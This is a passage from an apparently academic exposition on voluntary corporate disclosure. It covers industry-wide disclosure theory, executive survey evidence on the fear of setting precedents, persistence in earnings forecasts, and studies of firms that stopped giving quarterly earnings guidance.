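The models discussed so far each have only one firm. Dye and Sridhar (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, noticed that firms in an industry often disclose one after another. When Citibank announced how much of its Third World lending was in default, many other large banks did the same. After Chambers Development wrote off some of the costs of its waste disposal arrangements, many other waste companies took write-offs too. Several insurers, one after another, published what they might owe for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew and for earthquakes in Los Angeles. Dye and Sridhar argue that in each case managers were trying to influence investors' views of what their firms were worth, rather than the actions of competitors.

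Their theory has several firms and two dates, and it changes one assumption of the single-date model by supposing that if one firm in an industry has a piece of information, the others are more likely to have it too. Each disclosure at the first date therefore makes investors more suspicious of the firms that are still silent at the second, which lowers those firms' market prices.

An example with three firms shows how this works, again with illustrative numbers. Firms A, B and C are in the same industry, and each is worth anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others. In half of industries the figure is easy to measure and each firm has it with probability 0.9, while in the other half it is hard to measure and the probability is 0.1. Investors don't know which kind of industry this is. Publishing is free, the firms decide in the order A, B, C, and each manager cares only about the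 price on the day.

**Firm A** decides whether to publish while investors know nothing about the industry. The chance that it has no figure is 0.5, so investors price it at 41 if it stays silent, as before. Suppose A is worth 60, so it publishes.

**Firm B** now faces better-informed investors. A firm in an easy industry is nine times as likely to publish as a firm in a hard one, so investors raise the chance that the industry is easy from 50% to 90%. The chance that B has a figure is then

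(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82,

and the price of B's silence is 30. Suppose B is worth 35. It would have stayed silent if it had gone first, because 35 is less than 41, but now it publishes.

**Firm C** decides whether to publish after two other firms have done so. Investors are by then almost 99% sure that the industry is easy and 89% sure that C has a figure, so they would value C at 25 if it stayed silent. If C is worth 28, it publishes, though it would have stayed silent if only A had published.

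A's and B's figures make it harder for C to pass as a firm that has nothing to publish, but they give no information about how much C is worth. The table shows C's position after each possible history.

| What A and B did | Chance that C has a figure | Price of C's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Both were silent | 27% | 46 |
| A was silent, B published | 76% | 33 |
| A published, B was silent | 72% | 34 |
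| Both published | 89% | 25 |

C benefits when A and B stay silent, because it can then earn 46 by staying silent too, compared with 41 if it publishes first. All the firms therefore benefit when none of them publishes, and the first to publish takes away some of that benefit from the others.

Rivals' disclosures also weaken the implicit commitment. Once rivals have published, investors already think the firm probably has a figure too, so publishing one does less to change their belief. In the two-year example, the threshold for a first figure was 29 instead of 50 when investors were 90% sure that the firm had one, which is roughly how sure they are about C after two disclosures.

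Firms may disclose at around the same time without reacting to each other. After a hurricane, for example, every insurer has a loss to estimate, and they may simply finish within weeks of each other. However, there is some evidence of a direct link through shared investors. *Investor overlap and diffusion of disclosure practices* examines annual reports in which some American firms gave more figures on market risk than the securities regulator required. Other firms were more likely to follow the first mover if the two had come to share more investors, especially large institutions, over the previous year. The study controls for ordinary herding within the industry. Its result is consistent with investors seeing a figure from one company and expecting it from the next, but they may also simply ask for it.

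### Observations that would separate the models

The models differ in what they predict about the first figure a firm publishes. If the implicit commitment holds firms back, that figure should be unusually good. In the two-year example, firms that start are worth at least 50, and 75 on average, compared with an average of 71 when there is only one date. Aghamolla and An's model predicts that firms also start with figures that would not be worth publishing at a single date, as the firm worth 114 does. In Beyer and Dye's model, firms may publish even the worst forecast.

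A mediocre first figure would not refute Einhorn and Ziv's model, which allows one if the manager is impatient or investors are nearly sure that the firm has the figure. A good first figure would not confirm the model, because the single-date theories also predict one.

A firm's share price when it next stays silent is more informative. If two firms are silent this year and their accounts later show the same results, but only one published a figure last year, Einhorn and Ziv predict a lower price for the firm that published. Aghamolla and An predict a higher one, and so do Beyer and Dye if last year's figure was bad.

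Publishing once makes another disclosure more likely under the implicit commitment but less likely in Aghamolla and An's model. Firms' actual disclosure decisions are strongly positively correlated from year to year, which is evidence against Aghamolla and An's model as an account of regular earnings guidance. Their model suits occasional announcements better, such as news of a research project.

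Einhorn and Ziv expect firms in stable environments to be more reluctant to start disclosing, but Aghamolla and An expect more early disclosure when profitability persists. Dye advises managers of firms with persistent earnings to publish more aggressively if they want a reputation for openness. A test would have to separate steady profits from a steady ability to measure them, because the implicit commitment comes from that ability.

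If rivals affect disclosure, firms that start later should have progressively weaker figures. In the three-firm example, the first firm to publish is worth 71 on average, the second 65 and the third 62. The share price of a silent firm should also fall on the day a rival publishes. A fall after a rival's good figure would be the strongest evidence of a rival effect, because good news from a similar firm would normally raise the price, unless the rival had won its profits at the silent firm's expense.

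## What finance chiefs say, and whether past disclosure binds them

Einhorn and Ziv assume that managers look ahead and hesitate to disclose a first figure because they expect it to make later silence more damaging. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives what holds them back from disclosing. Most respondents were chief financial officers (CFOs). The survey was published three years before Einhorn and Ziv's paper, and the researchers note that the fear of setting a precedent had received little academic attention.

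### What the executives said

The researchers e-mailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and approached others through two university forums, receiving 267 replies. They collected 134 more on paper at a conference in New York in November 2003. About one in ten of the people they asked took part, and most of the analysis covers the 312 respondents who worked for public companies.

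One question listed six reasons for limiting voluntary communication of financial information. The table shows how many of the roughly 305 public firms that answered agreed or disagreed with each reason. The rest were neutral.

| Reason for limiting voluntary disclosure | Agree or strongly agree | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a precedent that may be difficult to continue | 69.6% | 14.7% |
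| Avoid giving away company secrets or harming the firm's competitive position | 58.8% | 24.8% |
| Avoid lawsuits if results don't match forward-looking statements | 46.4% | 25.5% |
| Avoid follow-up questions about unimportant items | 36.7% | 30.5% |
| Avoid unwanted scrutiny by regulators | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Avoid unwanted scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 16.8% | 54.8% |

Precedent came 11 percentage points ahead of protecting company secrets, the proprietary-cost explanation that Verrecchia found most compelling, and 23 points ahead of lawsuits. Technology firms ranked the three reasons in the same order but cited each more often, with 78% citing precedent, 68% company secrets and 61% lawsuits.

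The researchers also interviewed 20 executives. According to the working paper of the same title (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), the interviews lasted 40 to 90 minutes and most were by telephone. The researchers promised anonymity, began with open questions about the firm's disclosure policy and left the riskier questions until later. They chose the firms for variety rather than at random.

Several of these executives said they would not issue an earnings forecast, or start publishing non-financial indicators of future results, because they might later want to stop. One compared it to getting on a treadmill that you cannot get off. Once a firm starts, he said, the market expects the figure every quarter, whether the news is good or bad. A few interviewees also said they did not want to hand information to competitors "on a platter", even when competitors could work out part of it from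 trade journals.

The same executives also gave strong reasons for disclosing. Of those surveyed, 92.1% agreed that voluntary disclosure promotes a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting, and 81.9% agreed that it reduces the risk investors attach to the shares for lack of information. About a quarter said that their firm releases bad news faster than good news, and 77% of these agreed that doing so improves the firm's reputation, which is the motive in Beyer and Dye's model. Many executives evidently believe both that openness earns trust and that publishing a first figure creates a burden, so the survey does not favour one group of models over the other.

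### How far to trust the answers

Graham and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. Surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions. Respondents may misunderstand a question, or repeat explanations they learned in business school. They may also differ from the executives who didn't reply, who outnumbered them by about nine to one.

The worry that executives were repeating business-school theory seems less serious for their answers about precedent than for those about company secrets, because proprietary cost was already a standard part of disclosure theory in 2003 and the implicit commitment to keep disclosing was not. Executives may also have preferred to give respectable reasons, which is harder to dismiss. Few would tell a researcher that they withhold figures to escape their own shareholders' attention, and only 16.8% did. Graham and colleagues doubt that answer because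 the same executives put great weight on their careers and reputations elsewhere in the study. But 78% of them admitted that they would give up some economic value to make earnings look smoother, so they were not consistently guarded.

Executives may also cite precedent to hide another motive. Among firms where insiders owned a large share of the stock, 74.8% cited precedent, compared with 61.8% where insiders owned little. Insider ownership was the only firm characteristic that made a statistically reliable difference to the answer. Graham and colleagues suggest that insiders may be protecting the advantage of knowing more than other shareholders. A regular series would make it harder for them to delay bad news.

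A precedent can be "difficult to continue" because the next figure may be poor, or just because someone has to prepare it every quarter. The treadmill remark mentions bad news, which suggests a fear of poor figures. But 66.7% of executives at the 46 private firms in the survey also cited precedent, nearly the same share as at public firms. A private firm has no daily share price that could fall if it stopped disclosing, though it may have lenders and outside owners who would notice a missing figure.

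Executives also cited the fear of precedent about as often at firms that give a lot of earnings guidance (68.4%) as at firms that give little (70.8%). If the fear kept firms from starting a series, one might expect it to be much more common at firms that give little guidance. Concern about company secrets does differ in this way, at 55.1% and 66.4%. The theory could still be right, because executives who already guide every quarter know from experience what a series demands and may fear starting another. The survey cannot test this because it didn't collect examples of figures that firms had decided against publishing.

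### Does one disclosure cause the next?

If executives are right that past disclosure binds them, publishing a forecast this year should make a firm more likely to publish one next year. Firms that forecast in one year usually forecast in the next, which is consistent with this, but they may simply have the same reasons to forecast in both years.

The two explanations can look very similar, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a group of firms publish a forecast in any year. Of the firms that publish in one year, 82% publish in the next, compared with 18% of those that don't.

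- **Unchanging traits.** Half of the firms are talkative and publish in nine years out of ten, whatever they did the year before. The other half are reticent and publish in one year out of ten. A firm that published this year is talkative with probability 0.9, so the chance that it publishes next year is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.
- **True persistence.** The firms are all alike. Each has an 82% chance of publishing if it published the year before, and an 18% chance if it did not.

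No set of data covering only two years can separate these. With a third year, their predictions differ.

| What the firm did in years 1 and 2 | Chance of publishing in year 3 with unchanging traits | Chance of publishing in year 3 with true persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Published in both | 89% | 82% |
| Silent, then published | 50% | 82% |
| Published, then silent | 50% | 18% |
| Silent in both | 11% | 18% |
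| Silent, then published only because an outside event forced it to | 18% | 82% |

If a firm's unchanging traits determine whether it publishes forecasts, only the number of past forecasts helps predict whether it will publish again. A firm that published in one of the past two years has an even chance of publishing again, whichever year it was. Under true persistence, where publishing in one year itself makes publishing in the next more likely, only the latest year helps predict what the firm will do.

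Even longer histories are not enough to show that past disclosure causes later disclosure, because a firm's circumstances may change slowly. Suppose a company spends four years trying to attract new shareholders, publishes forecasts throughout and then loses interest. Its unbroken run of forecasts would look like true persistence, although none of them caused the next.

The last row of the table avoids this problem. If something unrelated to a firm's own plans makes it publish once, that disclosure doesn't reflect the firm's traits or circumstances. If the firm then keeps publishing after the pressure has gone, the first disclosure is the likely cause.

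Economists call an event of this kind a quasi-natural experiment because it affects some firms and not others, much as a treatment in an experiment would. A researcher could use the brokerage closures that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied to check whether the firms that responded with more guidance still gave more after new analysts had replaced the ones they lost.

### What the state-dependence study found

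*Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* uses a quasi-natural experiment and a statistical model to study managers' forecasts. Structural state dependence, or true persistence, means that the past decision itself changes the present one.

The model is a Bayesian hierarchical model. It allows each firm its own tendencies but assumes that they come from a common distribution, which the researcher estimates at the same time. This helps when each firm's history is short. Suppose a firm has published forecasts in four years out of five. It may be unusually inclined to publish, or it may be an average firm whose first forecast led to the others, and five years of data are hardly enough to tell which. Judged on its own record, the firm would look unusually inclined to publish. The hierarchical model also uses the other firms' records, so it is less likely to mistake a chance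 run of forecasts for a lasting tendency.

The study finds that past forecasts make later ones more likely, and that this effect explains 70.3% of the correlation between a firm's forecasting decisions over time. The rest would come from traits and circumstances that persist on their own.

In the two-year example of the implicit commitment, firms that published in year 1 are 48 percentage points more likely to publish in year 2 than firms that were silent. Comparing only firms that had a figure in year 1 separates the effect of publishing from the effect of having a figure. Those that published it have a 68% chance of publishing in year 2, and those that hid it have a 50% chance, so publishing accounts for 18 of the 48 points, or 38%. The study's estimate for real forecasts, 70.3%, is nearly twice as high. The example's numbers are invented, so this comparison doesn't test the theory, but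 it does show that 70.3% is a large share even by the standards of a model built around commitment.

A second finding fits Einhorn and Ziv more specifically. Earlier research had found that firms are more likely to disclose when they are performing well, and the study reports that this link is stronger where past decisions have more influence on present ones. In the two-year example, the higher threshold for a first figure widened the gap in average value between firms that published and those that stayed silent from 29 points to 33. Unchanging traits alone would not obviously explain this stronger link.

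### Another source of persistence

Investors' opinions also change slowly, as *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* emphasises. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of a company that is 10% more likely to disclose this year because investors are pessimistic about it. On average, it is also 10% more likely to disclose the next year and 8% more likely in the fifth. It keeps disclosing because investors remain too pessimistic and it has good reason to correct them each time.

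This is neither an unchanging trait nor an effect of the earlier disclosure. The investor-learning study estimates that about 24% of firms would have decided differently if investors had known how profitable they were. The total information reaching the market would have changed by only 3.9%, presumably because some firms would have published more and others less.

The share of persistence that this study traces to investors' beliefs cannot be added to the 70.3%. The investor-learning model treats each year as a separate decision, so it assumes that the firm's past choices have no effect of their own. A model of state dependence that left out investors' slow-moving opinions would have the opposite flaw and attribute some of their effect to past disclosure. An outside event that changes disclosure but not those opinions guards against this error, so the quasi-natural experiment is the more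 persuasive half of the state-dependence study's design.

### Fear of the precedent and the habit of disclosing

The survey records what managers believe before they act, while the forecast data record what managers do but not why. The executives' fear would make little sense if firms dropped a series as easily as they started it, and the 70.3% estimate suggests that they do not. The executives' answers also offer a motive for the pattern in the forecast data.

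A past forecast could lead to the next even if managers don't fear what investors will infer from silence. Once a finance department has built a forecasting process, the second forecast costs less than the first. Analysts who have received one forecast ask for another, and some managers probably continue because nobody has proposed stopping. All of these would count as state dependence, but a firm that continues for these reasons could stop without much harm to its share price.

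The evidence is also better on continuing disclosure than on starting it. True persistence applies to silence as well, so a firm that published nothing last year is less likely to publish this year for that reason alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues found few firms giving guidance for the first time, which is consistent with this. But silence could persist because the first forecast is the most expensive to produce, not because managers dread the ones that must follow. Neither the survey nor the forecast data show how many figures managers prepared and then decided not to publish.

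The two accounts make different predictions about firms that stop. If managers continue because investors would take silence as a sign of bad news, share prices should fall when a firm ends its series. If they continue out of habit or because it is cheap, prices should hardly move unless bad results come out at the same time.

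## What happened to firms that stopped giving earnings guidance

Many American companies stopped giving earnings guidance in the early 2000s, which allowed researchers to test whether share prices fall when a series ends.

Guidance had become more common after 1995, when Congress created a safe harbour that protects a company from lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, as long as the company included suitable warnings. Many companies also guided analysts in private, for example by commenting on the analysts' earnings models. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, prohibited companies from giving selected analysts and investors information they had not given to everyone. After that, a company that stopped guiding in public could not legally continue in private.

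On 13 December 2002, Coca-Cola announced that it would no longer forecast its quarterly or annual earnings per share, saying that short-term guidance distracted from its long-term strategy. AT&T, McDonald's and others soon made similar announcements. In surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional association for staff who deal with shareholders, the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75% in 2003 to 61% in 2005, while the share giving only annual guidance rose from 16% to 28%. FCLTGlobal, an organisation that campaigns against quarterly guidance, reports that nearly half of large American companies gave it in 2004, compared with 21% in a later survey.

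### Finding the companies that stopped

A stopper is a firm that gave guidance regularly and then stopped. Some stoppers, called announcers, say publicly that they are stopping. Quiet stoppers stop publishing forecasts without announcing it.

Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, identified 96 companies that announced they were ending quarterly guidance. They searched press releases and conference call transcripts from October 2000 to January 2006 for phrases such as "no longer" near words such as "guidance". Of the 96 companies, 72 stopped giving guidance altogether and 24 switched to annual guidance. The sample excludes companies that had only suspended guidance until their business became easier to predict.

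Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, used a database of company forecasts to find companies that had stopped giving guidance, whether or not they had announced it. They counted a company as a stopper if it gave guidance in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then none in the next four. In the database, 353 companies appeared to have stopped between 2002 and early 2005, but a news search showed that 94 of them had continued to guide. After further exclusions, such as acquired companies, 222 stoppers remained. They compared these with 676 companies that kept guiding.

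Only 26 of the 222 firms that stopped had announced their decision, so Chen and colleagues' results describe a small minority of such firms. Most of the 222 continued to give annual forecasts, and only 31 dropped both kinds.

### Who stopped, and the reasons they gave

In Chen and colleagues' study, about 28% of the firms that announced they were stopping guidance gave no reason. Of those that gave one, 25% said that their earnings were hard to predict and 23% that they wanted to focus on the long term. At least 13 companies said they were following others. In January 2003, for example, the medical equipment maker Datascope said it was stopping "along with other leading companies". None of the 26 firms whose announcements Houston and colleagues listed gave poor performance as a reason.

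Both studies nevertheless found that companies that stopped giving guidance had been doing worse than those that continued. The table gives averages over the two years before the stop in the first study and over one year in the second. Share returns, however, cover one year in both.

| Before the stop | Announcers (Chen and colleagues) | Companies that kept guiding | All stoppers (Houston and colleagues) | Companies that kept guiding |
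|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share return relative to the market | −10% | +17% | −24% | 0% |
| Quarters with a loss | 30% | 23% | 28% | 18% |
| Quarters in which earnings met or beat analysts' forecasts | 80% | 84% | 69% | 83% |
| Number of analysts following the company | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

If companies stopped giving guidance to focus on the long term, we would expect their shareholders to be patient investors. But Chen and colleagues found that companies with larger stakes held by public pension funds or by shareholders owning more than 5% were no more likely to stop. Houston and colleagues found some support for the reasons companies gave. The companies that stopped had earnings that were harder to forecast, and 20% of them had recently changed their chief executive or finance chief, compared with 9% of the others. A new manager may bring a new policy, or may not want to be held to a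 predecessor's forecasts.

Chen and colleagues also found that companies with a longer record of guidance were less likely to stop. Each forecast may strengthen an implicit commitment to continue, or some companies may be more inclined to publish guidance than others.

Houston and colleagues' quarterly figures show when companies stopped relative to their troubles.

| Share of companies | Four quarters before the stop | Last quarter before the stop | First silent quarter | Fourth silent quarter |
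|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppers with earnings below the previous year's | 39% | 52% | 47% | 36% |
| Others with earnings below the previous year's | 34% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Stoppers that met or beat analysts' forecasts | 76% | 64% | 66% | 63% |
| Others that met or beat analysts' forecasts | 80% | 83% | 83% | 78% |

Firms' results worsened until they stopped giving guidance, then levelled off. By the fourth quarter without guidance, the share of these firms with falling earnings was almost back to normal, partly because their earnings were now being compared with those of a poor year. They still missed analysts' forecasts much more often than other companies. Investors who expected them to do worse than companies that still gave guidance were right on average, but much of the bad news was already public.

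### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price responds to news. The researcher finds the date when investors learned the news and calculates the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return expected from the market's movement. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5% for each 1% that the market moves. If the market rises 1% over three days while the share falls 5%, the expected return is +1.5% and the abnormal return is −6.5%.

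The usual period runs from the day before the announcement to the day after it, to include leaks and any news released after trading closed. Other events would affect a longer period. Investors should already have priced in whatever they knew before the period began, such as a year of poor results, which is the method's main strength for studying firms that stopped giving guidance.

A three-day abnormal return of -5% for one company could be chance, because shares of the companies that Chen and colleagues studied typically moved by about 3% a day, or about 5% over three days. Averaging over many companies cancels much of this random movement if they make their announcements on different dates. If most companies announce in the same week, an industry-wide shock that week could look like a response to the announcements. Many of the companies stopped giving guidance in early 2003, just after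 Coca-Cola did, so Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect for each company separately. The average was still clearly negative.

The method requires an announcement date and news that surprises investors. If investors already expect a company to stop, its price falls earlier and the study understates the response. Companies that stop without announcing it have no such date, although investors may eventually notice the missing forecast. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* (Zhou and Zhou, 2020) reports that share prices respond to missing guidance with a delay, which would make the response harder to measure.

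### How share prices responded

Chen and colleagues ran an event study of the 73 announcers for which they had data. About two thirds had negative abnormal returns, and the average for all 73 was about −3.2%. The average was −4.8% for the 19 companies that announced the stop by itself and −2.7% for the 54 that announced it together with their quarterly earnings. They report −4.8% as the average response, but that figure comes from a statistical model that separates the two groups, and it applies only to the 19 companies.

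The difference between the groups could easily be chance. For the 19 companies, the study's statistics imply a plausible range from about −9% to −1%, which is good evidence that prices fell but much weaker evidence of how far.

Chen and colleagues considered two explanations for the fall. Investors may have taken the end of guidance as a sign of poor results to come, or they may have seen the shares as riskier without it and paid less for them to get a higher return.

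The researchers tested whether share prices fell because investors expected worse results or because they saw the shares as riskier. For the first explanation, they measured how much analysts changed their forecasts for the quarter after the stop. Companies whose forecasts fell more had larger price falls when they announced the stop. For a company with a $50 share price, a forecast cut of 10 cents went with an additional fall of about half a percentage point. For the second, they used beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. The average beta rose by 0.55 for companies that stopped and by 0.17 for companies that kept guiding, but the companies whose beta rose most did not have larger price falls. The researchers concluded that investors were mainly revising their expectations of future results.

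The forecast test compares analysts' forecasts from the quarter before a company stopped giving guidance with those from the quarter after, so the change reflects everything analysts learned in between, including from an earnings report. The test shows that prices fell most at companies whose prospects were getting worse, but not that investors learned this from the decision to stop.

After allowing for changes in forecasts, the model still estimates a 4.8% fall for companies that announced the stop by itself. For companies that announced it with their earnings, the model's estimates add up to a rise of about 1.6% where neither the earnings nor the later forecasts held a surprise. This calculation uses only 53 companies. The part of the fall that earnings news and forecast changes cannot explain therefore comes from at most 19 companies.

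Returns were also about 6 percentage points higher for companies that said they were stopping to focus on the long term, other things being equal. Investors may have believed them, or those companies may have had better prospects that the model does not measure. Companies that had met or beaten analysts' forecasts more often also had smaller falls.

### Announcing the stop or saying nothing

The published version of the study, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2011), covers firms that stopped giving guidance quietly as well as those that announced it. Like the 2006 version, it finds that firms that stopped had performed poorly beforehand and that share prices fell around the announcement, but it differs from that version on two points.

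The earlier version found no sign that patient shareholders lead companies to stop. The later one gives two reasons why companies announce that they are stopping: they have long-term investors, or they do not expect to have good news. The earlier version also found some evidence that companies that stopped had steadier share prices than those that kept guiding, whereas the later one finds that they operated in more uncertain environments. The later version adds companies that stopped without announcing it, which may explain both differences. Compared with those companies, the ones that made an announcement may stand out more clearly for having patient shareholders.

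The 2011 article describes an announcement as a commitment not to disclose. If a company promises to publish no forecasts whatever happens, and investors believe it, its later silence doesn't suggest that it is hiding bad news. The bad news then affects the share price once, on the day of the announcement. But the company can no longer publish a good forecast without breaking its word, which matters less if it doesn't expect to have one.

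Houston and colleagues compared 19 firms that announced they were stopping guidance with 183 that stopped without an announcement. The announcers had better recent earnings, worse recent share returns and more changes of top management, and they came from industries where guidance was more common. Investors in those industries would be more likely to notice a missing forecast, which may give a company more reason to explain itself. With only 19 announcers, none of these differences is certain.

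### What changed after guidance ended

Analysts use guidance to prepare their forecasts, and both studies found that these forecasts became less accurate and varied more from analyst to analyst after guidance ended. In the 2006 version of Chen and colleagues' study, the average forecast error rose from 43% to 73% of the forecast for companies that announced they would stop giving guidance, and fell from 27% to 23% for companies that continued.

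A few extreme cases account for much of this difference. The median error rose from 9% to 14% for companies that announced they would stop guiding and from 7% to 13% for those that kept guiding, a similar increase. Houston and colleagues used a larger sample and a method that gives less weight to extreme cases, and still found that forecast errors rose more for companies that stopped guiding than for others. The extra error was small, a little over one cent a quarter for a $40 share.

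Studies seem to disagree about whether companies lost analysts after they stopped giving guidance. Chen and colleagues found no change in the number of analysts following them. Houston and colleagues found that stoppers had about 0.6 fewer analysts than if they had followed the same trend as other companies. The number following stoppers hardly changed, while companies that kept guiding gained 0.7 analysts on average. For the 20 companies in that study's sample that announced the stop in their first quarter without guidance or the next one, the estimated shortfall was only 0.2 analysts and could be due to chance, which would reconcile the two studies.

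Companies that stop giving guidance often promise to publish other information instead. Chen and colleagues found that when companies announced they were stopping, their earnings press releases had on average 9% more words in the quarter after the stop than in the quarter before. Houston and colleagues counted statements about the future, such as planned store openings, expected profit margins and capital spending, in press releases, quarterly reports and conference calls. Of 97 companies that stopped, 46 made fewer such statements afterward, 30 made more and 21 made the same number. Counting these statements is closer to measuring what the companies promised, since a press release may be longer because the company has a loss to explain.

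Investors relied more on analysts after companies stopped publishing their own forecasts. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel (2023), in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research*, found that share prices moved more when analysts changed their recommendations on a company that had stopped quarterly guidance. The increase was larger for companies that were hard for outsiders to understand or had given more detailed guidance. Analysts also wrote longer and more frequent reports, with more information about the future. Investors can pay more attention to an analyst's forecasts even when those forecasts become less accurate, because they have lost a better source.

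Chen and colleagues also report that before firms stopped giving guidance, their stock returns in the weeks before an earnings announcement already reflected much of the news in it. After they stopped, returns reflected much less. But at firms that kept giving guidance, those returns reflected hardly any of the news in either period, which is odd if guidance was what informed investors early. Share volatility did not change unusually at the firms that stopped, although managers often worry that it will.

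### Whether companies invested more

Advocates of stopping predicted that managers would invest more once they no longer had a quarterly target to hit. *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005) seemed to support this, finding that companies that guided frequently between 2001 and 2003 spent less on research and development than companies that guided occasionally. The frequent guiders also met analysts' forecasts more often, and their earnings grew more slowly. The researchers caution that guidance may not be the cause, because managers who already think short-term may be more inclined to give it.

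Houston and colleagues tested whether firms invested more after they stopped giving guidance. They compared each firm's investment before it stopped with its investment over the next two years, adjusting for its industry's level of investment and changes in its own profitability. Total spending on equipment, buildings and research did not rise compared with firms that kept giving guidance. Among the 77 firms that stopped and had research spending, that spending rose by 0.14% of total assets a quarter. The increase disappeared when the researchers used a method less sensitive to extreme cases, and they call the result very tentative.

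Following the same companies over time removes the effect of constant differences between companies that disclose more and those that disclose less, but not the effect of the troubles that led companies to stop guiding. A struggling company might have cut investment more if it had kept guiding. Houston and colleagues control for profitability to reduce this problem.

Stopping guidance may have had more effect on who owned the shares. *Does the cessation of quarterly earnings guidance reduce investors' short-termism?* (2017) reports that after companies stopped, their investors put more weight on long-term earnings, compared with investors in companies that kept guiding. This result is consistent with Houston and colleagues', since managers may keep their old habits or pay arrangements after the shareholders change.

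### Companies that started again

Of the 222 companies in Houston and colleagues' sample that stopped giving quarterly guidance, 68 (31%) had resumed by October 2006, typically after six quarters. While they were silent, the companies that later resumed had fewer loss-making quarters and better earnings growth than those that didn't. This fits a disclosure threshold, in which companies stop giving guidance when their news is poor and resume when it improves. Houston and colleagues also see the resumptions as a sign that investors wanted guidance, because the companies that resumed had more volatile share prices.

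In Chen and colleagues' 2006 sample, only four of the 96 companies that announced they were stopping guidance seem to have resumed it. The two studies followed companies for different lengths of time, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that announcing a stop commits a company more than stopping quietly does.

Palmon and colleagues found that analysts' recommendations became more influential after companies stopped giving guidance, and lost that additional influence when companies resumed. The reversal is better evidence that guidance itself matters than the first change alone, because the effect of a lasting change at the company, such as a new line of business, should have persisted. But companies tend to resume guidance when their results improve, so analysts may simply be more influential while a company is in trouble.

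### Did stopping cause the fall?

Poor prospects can lead a company to stop giving earnings guidance and can also lower its share price. This is a selection problem, because the companies that stop are not a random sample of those that could have.

Suppose 1,000 companies give guidance. Shares in 300 of them are worth 90 because the companies have poor prospects, which their managers have just learned about. Shares in the other 700 are worth 100. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they price every share at the average, 97. Suppose also that stopping guidance does no harm in itself. Of the weak companies, 60 stop to avoid publishing a poor forecast, and 14 of the strong ones stop for other reasons.

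Investors who know these proportions will price the 74 stoppers at their average worth, 91.9, so an event study would correctly measure an abnormal return of −5.3%. But a weak company that continued to guide would have published a poor forecast, and its price would have fallen 7.2%, to 90. Stopping left weak companies about 2 points better off. Only the 14 strong companies lost by stopping, about 8 points each.

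Chen and colleagues also note that they cannot observe what would have happened to the stoppers if they had continued. They point out that the finance chiefs whom Graham and colleagues surveyed thought it worse to miss their own forecast than never to have given one, so stopping may have been the better choice even though share prices fell. They also suggest that managers may not have known how much stopping would hurt share prices, since many stopped within months of Coca-Cola, before anyone could have measured the effect.

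In the example, the size of the fall also depends on how many other strong companies stop. If 70 strong companies stopped instead of 14, the average worth of a stopper would be 95.4 and the fall only 1.7%. Houston and colleagues note that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wanted companies to give up quarterly guidance, urged a large group of successful companies to stop so that stopping would not look like a sign of trouble. They also found that companies were more likely to stop when fewer other companies in their industry gave guidance. This agrees with Dye and Sridhar's theory, in which each rival's disclosure makes a firm's silence look worse.

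Bad news released with the announcement is a separate problem. Three quarters of the announcers in the 2006 study reported earnings at the same time, and some also lowered their existing forecasts. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, but this would miss other news that could lower the share price, such as a manager's gloomy remark about orders. The 19 companies that announced the stop separately avoid most of this problem, but they chose to do so and may differ from the rest.

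Chen and colleagues also used a statistical correction for selection when they studied what happened after companies stopped. The correction estimates each company's probability of stopping from characteristics such as its past returns and number of analysts, then uses that estimate to adjust for unmeasured differences. It works well only if some of those characteristics affect the decision to stop without otherwise affecting the outcome. Past returns are unlikely to meet this condition, because a company in trouble is harder to forecast whether or not it gives guidance. Houston and colleagues report that their results held up under a similar correction, but they describe the results as associations, not proof of causation.

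Researchers would learn more from companies that stopped for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. The pandemic led many companies to stop at once, though it also made their earnings harder to predict.

Einhorn and Ziv predict that silence lowers a company's share price more if the company has disclosed regularly before. Testing this requires comparing silent companies that have given guidance with equally profitable ones that never have. The event studies compare a company's price after it stops with its price a few days earlier. They cannot include companies that never gave guidance, because those companies have no stop to announce. Unraveling alone could produce the same fall if investors thought that only a company with bad news would stop. A more direct test would be whether prices fell further for companies with a longer record of guidance. Chen and colleagues counted each company's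 past forecasts, but used the count only to explain which companies stopped, not how far their prices fell.

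## Whether audiences read silence correctly

Most of the companies that stopped giving guidance never announced it, so their investors had to notice a missing forecast and work out what it meant. Unraveling depends on outsiders doing both. In Grossman's model, buyers see an unlabelled box and conclude that it is empty, but real buyers may overlook the missing label or draw no conclusion from it.

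### A laboratory game

It is hard to judge whether audiences read a firm's silence correctly, because outsiders seldom learn what the firm knew. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows what information the sender has. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on the disclosure or the lack of one.

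Suppose, as an illustration of such a game, that a sender sees a number equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. He may show it or stay silent, but may not lie. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. If everyone reasons as Grossman's buyers do, senders show every number above 1, and receivers respond to silence by guessing 1. But if receivers infer nothing from silence, they guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by hiding it. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess too high by 1.5 on average.

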